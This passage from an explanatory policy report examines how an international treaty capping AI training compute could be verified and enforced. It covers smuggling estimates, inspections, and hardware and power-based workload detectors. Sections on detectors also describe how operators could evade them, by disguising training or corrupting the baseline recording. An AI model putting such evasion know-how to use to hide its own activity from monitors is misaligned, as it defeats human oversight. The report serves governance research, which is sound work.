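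- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated volume each one handles, then added an allowance for chips that bypass them. This gave about 700,000.

The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025) also checked the Chinese market directly and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy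 and probably unreliable.

One case shows how a treaty body could use such records. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors could start by asking about the gap of about 50,000, though it does not prove smuggling.

States can also look for discrepancies in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and identified three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. On one, universities and research institutes acquired the chips directly.

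These figures describe a smuggling trade that only one side is trying to stop. Reselling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to look for them. If China joined a treaty, it would have to find and declare the smuggled chips, and it could question the dealers. The United States would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete, starting from an estimate of smuggled chips that could be more than 900,000 H100-equivalents too low or more than 300,000 too high.

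### People who might talk

A secret project also needs people to buy, install and repair its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence as three separate ways to verify an agreement, and satellite images only as a supplement. These three methods need little or no new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. But it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

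The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. With 200 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. Real colleagues do not decide independently, and a government can choose loyal ones and frighten the rest. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

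Article X of MIRI's draft is meant to make each person more likely to report. It bans retaliation against informants and their families, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and requires states to offer them asylum. A 1992 US law similarly offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards because some governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

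Spreading the chips across many sites would make them harder to find by satellite but would involve more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit each one. This argument is convincing for a project of that size, but much less so for one with a few dozen chips.

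Under Article IX, the United States and China would also look for banned research. They would interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics, track where they went to work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. A scientist's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, though this might discourage the scientist from speaking freely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible measures of this kind, some aimed at secret projects.

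Governments can also offer scientists other work. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research to do, so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge abroad. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost far more, given what AI companies pay them.

Estimates of the overall chance of catching a hidden project rest mostly on judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the chance depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. One participant in an online debate about limits on training runs put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, but assumed that the great powers had already dismantled much of their chip industry. Epoch AI's 25% estimate for smuggling isn't directly comparable either, because a smuggler can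 sell chips and disappear, whereas a training project has to keep them running for months.

### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors have to visit a suspected site, because neither a satellite image nor an informant can prove what is inside a building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The convention's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and can delay full access for up to four and a half days after the inspectors arrive in the country.

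No state requested such an inspection in the first quarter-century after the convention took effect in 1997. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury, Britain invited the treaty's experts to confirm which poison the attackers had used, but did not demand to inspect a site in Russia. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing may help a guilty state clear its name, and can expect a demand in return. It might also have to reveal how it learned about the site. The right to demand inspections may deter some cheating, but it has never been tested against a state that resists.

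MIRI's draft borrows the idea and shortens the timetable. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials from other parties may watch it and search vehicles that leave. Moving thousands of chips unnoticed in that time would be very hard, although four servers would fit in a van. No state would have to accept more than twenty inspections a year, which is far too few for random searches, so inspectors would need good information.

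The draft also reverses the convention's voting rule, with much larger consequences. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it. The draft instead requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one. Any accused state could also object to individual inspectors, because both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. Negotiators could fix the voting problem by adopting the convention's rule, but with a council of only two, they would also have to take away the accused state's vote.

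Even then, a determined government could turn inspectors away. In February 1993 the IAEA, acting partly on intelligence from its members, demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal convinced many governments that North Korea was hiding something, but they still did not know how much plutonium it had.

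## How could inspectors check what declared chips are doing?

Once a state has declared its data centres, inspectors know where its chips are but not what they are computing. The same H100s could run a chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and a large site could pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. Inspectors have to find out whether the chips are training a model, how many FLOP the run has used, and whether the developer is using permitted methods. They have to do this without learning the model's weights or the developer's code, since no government would open its data centres to a rival that could copy what it found there.

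Baker and colleagues divide the job into two checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described and that the site did nothing else. Both checks are needed because a method that detects lies about a declared run may miss a run the developer left out.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared sites to be easier to control than hidden ones. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off, a fallback included in MIRI's draft. This is reliable but expensive, because 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at MIRI's price and earn nothing while they are off. Most of the methods below are ways to let permitted work continue.

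### Counting chips and slowing the cables

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips. They could count the chips, install cameras, and put tamper-evident seals on the servers. The IAEA has long used cameras and seals in nuclear plants, so these methods are ready now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. However, inspectors cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

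Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips. During training, the groups must repeatedly share their adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, every exchange involves about 200 gigabytes, unless the developer compresses the data. A million words of chatbot output take up only about six megabytes, so a slow link would hardly affect a chatbot. It would, however, stop several groups from efficiently training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

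The example suits a cap near the present frontier better than MIRI's cap. A group of 128 H100s would need about 124 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months for one of 10²⁴. To enforce MIRI's cap with slow cables alone, inspectors would have to make the groups much smaller, and small groups may not run the largest existing models efficiently. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between sites, so the permitted cable speed would have to fall over time.

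### Repeating a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a more exact method in 2023, which draws on earlier work by Hengrui Jia and colleagues. It relies on fingerprints, which computer scientists call hashes. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a larger set of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The method has four steps:

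1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run).
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints, and the developer must show where in a transcript each one belongs.
4. Inspectors choose parts of the transcript at random and repeat the computation from one checkpoint to the next. If the result does not match, the transcript is false.

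Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of a site's records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it, however large the site. Enforcing MIRI's cap would take more checks, because a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.03% of the roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that a site with 100,000 H100s performs in a year. Inspectors would need about 9,400 checks for a 95% chance of finding false records that cover that share of the work. Computers could do that many checks, but people working by hand could not.

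Two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different results, because chips do not always perform operations in the same order. Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove this variation from inference with little overhead. For training, they cite experiments in which the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. A developer might also forge a transcript without doing the declared run. One defence is to choose the starting weights and data order by a lottery the developer cannot control. Another is to check that each checkpoint fits the most recent training data best. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and the lottery does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data as it learns. This is a serious gap, because developers use reinforcement learning for much of their post-training.

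Inspectors also need computers on which to repeat the developer's work. They would not trust the developer's own, and the developer would not send its model weights to a rival's. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", where the inspecting side would supply and operate the chips and the developer would control what information left the room, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared computing infrastructure a tall order.

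### Comparing the work with the chips' time

Repeating declared work shows that it took place, but the site could also have done undeclared work. To check for this, inspectors could estimate how long the declared work should have taken and compare that with how long the chips ran.

Suppose a site ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of chatbot work. In theory, an H100 can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on 8-bit numbers. If inspectors assume that chips achieve half of that in practice, the declared work accounts for

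2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a hidden run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's cap. But an honest site whose chips achieved only 39% of their theoretical speed would show the same gap. Baker and colleagues report that this percentage ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the chips, the program and how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest that inspectors use results from similar sites and help inefficient operators reach the assumed speed.

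Some error would remain, and a 1% error over a year at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times MIRI's cap. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which means roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Inspectors might be able to enforce a cap near the frontier with this kind of accounting, but they could not enforce MIRI's with it alone.

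### Reading the power supply

The electric current that a chip draws can show what the chip is doing. Training repeats a regular cycle of steps, which leaves a pattern in the current. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training a model. A detection program learned only the patterns of permitted work, then flagged anything different.

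The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training, so a new disguise could fool them. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari's with 98%. Against one kind of disguise that was not among those examples, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp added another test, which raised their detection rate to at least 98%.

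Kimpson's result is promising, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapted the disguises to beat the detector. If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

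The recording of permitted work is the weakest point. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and then fail to flag it. Inspectors can test the detector by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chip during the recording.

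### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of little use to a developer who cannot get the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit where a data centre's network connects to the outside world. It would fingerprint all the data passing through and send inspectors only the fingerprints, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared model had generated it.

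The device is meant to let two governments check each other's calculations without either having to trust a processor made by the other. It splits the light in the optical cables so that both sides can watch the signals. It would also rewrite the parts of each message that an operator could use to smuggle information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

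The design would not prevent a hidden run, and it covers only the cables. A model with 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive, so guards would also have to search people leaving the building.

Inspectors would learn more by tapping the connections inside the data centre, where chips exchange the results of their calculations. But Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only a sample of the data. The fastest links join chips directly, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware. Nobody yet knows how to work out from the intercepted data exactly which program the chips ran.

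### Security features inside the chips

A chip could also report on its own activity. Many chips have secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could record which code, data and model the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program without revealing their data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

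Baker and colleagues think that these features could eventually give the most exact evidence of any method, because with the others inspectors must infer from outside what a chip is doing. But people who control a chip can try to break its protections. In 2020 researchers led by a graduate student defeated an Intel security component with a high official certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Confidential Computing and related security technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory.

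Trust is even harder between rival governments. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not built a secret weakness into its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Inspectors could take random chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the published design under an electron microscope, but a modern chip can have up to a hundred layers. If current chips proved too insecure, replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

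### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is enough by itself, so Baker and colleagues combine them with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work in a system of six layers. In principle, each layer could check both declared and hidden computing.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main problem still to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Shows exactly what a chip has computed | Protecting the features against a hostile state |
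| Network taps | Could be added to some existing chips | Working out the program from the traffic |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated work | Could be added to existing chips | Judging efficiency and detecting forged transcripts |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start quickly | Reaching staff who are loyal or afraid |
| Interviews with staff | Could start quickly | Telling when staff are lying |
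| National intelligence | Does not need the other side's cooperation | Convincing other states of secret evidence |

If the layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, three together would have an 87.5% chance and all six would have a 98% chance. Real layers are not fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

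Baker and colleagues argue that the layers also strengthen one another. To defeat the security features in chips, for example, a state would need specialists to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the plan. But violators will choose whichever route inspectors watch least, so excellent checks on declared chips would push them towards hidden ones. This is another reason why inspectors would have to search for undeclared sites.

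### How long would it take?

Using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence takes little preparation, but Baker and colleagues think violators will probably be able to evade hardware-based methods until these have undergone substantial research, trial use and deliberate attempts to break them. This work had barely begun when they wrote in 2025. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices, about the price of 130 H100s, and another $2–10 million expected for similar research.

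Grants have funded Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, tamper-resistant devices that would sit beside a chip and check its work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They say most of the other methods they review need years of research. They still think states could verify many agreements very soon if governments granted enough physical access.

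The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes much more disagreement about hardware. Some experts believed that hardware good enough to verify an agreement between states could be ready for mass production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. The board therefore suggests starting with reports from developers and records that are hard to falsify. Cloud companies could also check that a developer had notified the authorities before renting it enough chips for a very large run. These measures would be quicker to set up, but they would not catch a government that ran its own data centre and was determined to cheat.

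A 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, covers both approaches. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the report's methods include inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chips, limits on cables, and software licences that chips would have to renew. Cankaya and colleagues drew on the report's idea of a "digital perimeter", a record of everything that enters and leaves a group of chips.

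By late 2026, researchers had done some of the work that these reports called for in 2025. They had tested power sensors on real chips, but only in laboratories, and had drawn up a detailed design for a network device that no one had yet built. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, slower cables and the power switch.

### Checking a declared run

Suppose a translation company wants to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which falls between MIRI's monitoring threshold and its cap. On 64 H100s this would take about three months. The disclosures that Scher and colleagues require would each give inspectors something to check:

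- **Training code.** Inspectors would compare it with the list of approved methods and use it to repeat parts of the run.
- **Expected FLOP.** The figure shows how many chips the company needs and for how long. If the site had 128 chips running, inspectors would ask what the other 64 were doing.
- **Training data.** Inspectors would look for signs of distillation from a stronger model.
- **Checkpoints.** The Coalition Technical Body could test them, and inspectors could repeat the computation between two of them.

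American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, so each government would see a good deal of the other's medium-sized projects. The approved list makes this easier to accept, because a company that uses only methods both governments already know has few secrets in its code. Its data might be more valuable than its code, especially if the data came from customers.

The company could try to avoid these checks by splitting the run into more than fifty parts, each below 10²² FLOP and so too small to need approval. Inspectors could catch this by comparing fingerprints, because each part after the first would start from the weights the previous part produced. They would need fingerprints from small runs too, which MIRI's draft otherwise leaves unmonitored.

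### Commercial and military secrets

The inspection methods that provide the best evidence also expose the most about a developer's secrets. Counting chips reveals almost nothing about a model, and power readings reveal little, but repeating part of a training run requires the weights, the code and the data. A rival that stole the weights would have the finished model without paying to train it.

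The proposals protect developers' secrets mainly by limiting how much information inspectors can take away, as trusted clusters and fingerprints both do. The developer could insist that inspectors read their instruments on site and under escort, as the IAEA's inspectors do. It could also open a random sample of the instruments to look for hidden transmitters. Checks that need human judgement are more difficult, because a person who studies a company's code will remember some of it. The Oxford Martin report considers physically isolating auditors who volunteer for this. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do these checks, because the developer could erase their memory afterwards, but are unsure when such systems will be reliable enough.

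Some of this security work would benefit developers even without a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that verifying compliance and protecting models from theft require much of the same hardware. It also warns that Confidential Computing is unlikely to withstand every method available to a state.

Military computers are harder to check. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on more than 40,000 AMD chips that could also train AI models. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors see its programs, and its simulations need fast cables, so slow ones would cripple them. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to chips that are poor at AI, or having inspectors recognise it by its pattern of activity. Power sensors like Kimpson's might help, since they do not need access to the code. If neither approach worked, the parties would have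 to exempt some military sites, where a forbidden model could then be trained.

The UN board notes that even the location and size of a data centre can be sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing such information when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped each side choose targets.

### Surveillance of ordinary people

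Checking a chatbot's work by repeating it needs a record of what its users typed, so under Cankaya and colleagues' design the operator would have to store every message for as long as the agreement required. The archive could hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, including questions about their health and politics. Inspectors would see only fingerprints and test results, but hackers or the operator's own government might get into the archive. Keeping it could also conflict with European law, which gives people a right to have personal data deleted.

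Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to companies and governments that use thousands of chips, partly to prevent government overreach. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could easily abuse them. MIRI's draft is more intrusive because its limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would also affect universities and hospitals.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They propose safeguards such as shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how governments use them. These safeguards would work best in countries with independent courts and a free press. China has neither, and the treaty would give its government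 another reason, approved by other countries, to watch its researchers.

The amount of surveillance a treaty needs depends largely on its compute cap. If the cap were near the present frontier, inspectors could concentrate on a few hundred large data centres and would mostly monitor companies. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to monitor much smaller sites, and more of them as algorithms improved.

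## What would happen to a state that broke the limit?

A government might try to keep a training limit but fail to control one of its companies, in which case it may need help more than punishment. It might instead cheat in secret, and deterring that requires it to fear that other states will find out and respond. Or it might break the limit openly, expelling the inspectors or never admitting them, and train whatever it liked. Other states would then have to respond before it finished training a dangerous model.

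### Help or punishment

If a company in a country with few AI inspectors trains a model just above the cap, the country has broken the treaty, even if its government knew nothing about the run, because the drafts make each party answerable for everyone within its jurisdiction. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom plan to cheat, and that most treaty violations happen because the rules are vague or governments lack the money and staff to carry them out. They thought negotiation and technical help usually worked better than sanctions, which also hurt the states that impose them.

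Russia phased out CFCs after donors paid to close the factories, which fits Chayes and Chayes's argument for helping states comply rather than punishing them. But George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that governments mostly comply because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires more gives states more to gain from cheating, so it needs heavier punishments. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about countries with no large training runs, since a training cap would require very little of them. The objection applies mainly to the United States and China, which would have to give up a great deal.

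Help would also do less to end a violation than it did with CFCs. Russia's violation ended when it closed its factories, but an illegal training run leaves behind a model that is easy to copy. A government that sincerely wanted to return to compliance would have to find and delete every copy, and foreign inspectors could never be certain that it had.

### A penalty that Canada never paid

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty looked strict. A country that exceeded its emissions allowance for 2008–2012 had to give up 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime.

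The penalty was flawed because the parties had yet to negotiate the next allowance, so a country facing a deduction of 130 million tonnes could demand an allowance 130 million tonnes larger, or refuse to take on a new target at all. The protocol also required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended, and Canada paid no penalty.

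If a training treaty deducted an illegal run from the violator's future allowance, the penalty would be delayed and would depend on the violator's cooperation. Penalties work better when other states can impose them at once and without the violator's help, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

### Cheating in secret

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even strong suspicion may not lead to punishment. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectors. Its strongest remedy is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

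Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 gave Britain and the United States much better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. They pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it mostly in private, because they had other business with him, including nuclear arms cuts, and did not want to weaken him at home. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union was never penalised for it, and the United States later helped to pay for dismantling an anthrax factory in Kazakhstan. The United States and China would also have much else at stake in their relations, so either might hesitate to accuse the other over a suspicious data centre.

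If a treaty slowed AI progress, a secret project could also take longer to train a model. Under present conditions, a training run of more than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a later run on newer chips would overtake it, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). With slower progress, the paper puts the longest worthwhile run at 740 days. In that time, 1,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some sixty times MIRI's cap.

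The chance of detection does not have to be high to deter a government that is doing well under the treaty. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out a game in which two countries agree to pause and each can secretly resume. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances unanswered, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the other country catches the cheat in time, it resumes development too, and the cheat's payoff falls to 1.0. When the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating therefore brings on average

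1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. A state that expected successful cheating to produce a superintelligence would want a much higher chance of detection.

The threat to resume development must also be credible. In Gan's game it is, because racing has a higher payoff (1.0) than waiting (0.6). But when Gan uses the risks from the scenario behind the model, where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than join in. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. These numbers are illustrative, but the difficulty is real, because governments are less able to deter cheating by threatening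 a race the more dangerous they think it would be.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which a country gets 1 from keeping the agreement and 0 from losing a race or from a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the country has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The paper acknowledges that this result depends heavily on how much a government values winning, which inspectors cannot measure.

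### MIRI's ladder of responses

Articles XI and XII of MIRI's draft set out a series of steps, from a question to an attack:

1. Any party that suspects a violation can ask the other state to explain. That state must acknowledge the inquiry within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed meetings of experts, or approve a challenge inspection.
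3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI work, make it give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
4. Parties can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they can sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its data centres.

Sanctions have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues point out that the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test did not stop its programme. Most of the UN sanctions on Iran ended after it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Iran wanted to sell its oil abroad, whereas North Korea had much less trade to lose. A state that needed foreign chips would be in a position more like Iran's.

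These escalating responses work least well against the United States and China, because each could veto a finding against itself in the Executive Council and a resolution in the UN Security Council. Article XII, however, lets any party act on "credible evidence" without the Executive Council's approval, subject to the Council's review afterwards. In a dispute between the two countries, the joint steps in the middle would be blocked, leaving only unanswered questions, each side's own sanctions, and force. If the accused state lost its vote, the accuser would be the only judge, so a panel of other parties would be more credible.

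The pause orders in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty are a milder response. They could work well against a company, because its own government would enforce them, but they would have little effect on a government running the project itself.

### The conditions on force and the case against it

Scher and colleagues put several conditions on the use of force. It must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies states must first try other means. The attacker must keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and may not use the attack to take territory, seize resources or overthrow a government. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended or the target state has surrendered the chips. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council can penalise a state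 that misuses the article.

Many treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think clarity deters violators and lets the treaty limit the use of force. They also argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

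The legal objection is that the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51, which Scher and colleagues invoke, allows self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but few accept strikes against a danger that may appear later. Training a model is not an armed attack, and its developers may intend no harm. A new treaty could not easily create a right to use force, because the Charter prevails over other treaties and no treaty can take rights away from a state that has not joined it.

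Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The strike may also have made the danger worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear work had been unfocused before the attack, and that it led Iraq's government to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

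A large data centre would be an easier target than a uranium plant inside a mountain, but bombing it would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. States that expected such attacks would have a reason to hide or scatter their chips, which would make verification harder. The evidence of a violation could also be wrong, as the evidence against Iraq was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

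Using force against a nuclear power might cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could lead to nuclear war, and both governments would know this before threatening one. Force is a more believable threat against smaller states, but few of them could train a frontier model. The threat might still deter a wealthy state that had bought enough chips and had no nuclear weapons.

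### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to lengthen it. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and American officials estimated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to at least a year.

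In AI, breakout time depends on how many chips a state already has and how large a run it wants. A state that kept a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a declared facility could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP less than three hours after expelling the inspectors. In the five days allowed for answering an inquiry, the cluster could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than forty times the cap.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
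|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's cap) | 28 hours | Under 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (largest published estimate) | 1.6 years | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 16 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |

The lower rows are a better guide to how long other states would have to respond, because passing the cap would not by itself be an emergency. With 100,000 chips, a violator would need about two months to match the largest published run, and longer if it had to prepare data or fix failed runs. With a million chips, it could match that run in a week, before most governments had agreed on sanctions. Better algorithms would shorten all these times.

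Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence may make breakout time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing models, and are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Their optimism is more plausible if the state breaking the limit is small than if it is the United States or China.

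A treaty could also lengthen breakout time by making clusters harder to convert. If only slow cables connected small groups of chips, which inspectors might require anyway, a violator would have to rewire the building before it could train a large model. If the parties kept the fast networking equipment in another country, the violator would have to replace it first. Rewiring might take weeks, which would be a large improvement on three hours.

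Breakout time would shrink during a long pause if states kept buying chips. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. If computing power doubles every six months during the pause, a follower that waits a year before breaking out needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7, although neither side's models have improved in the meantime.

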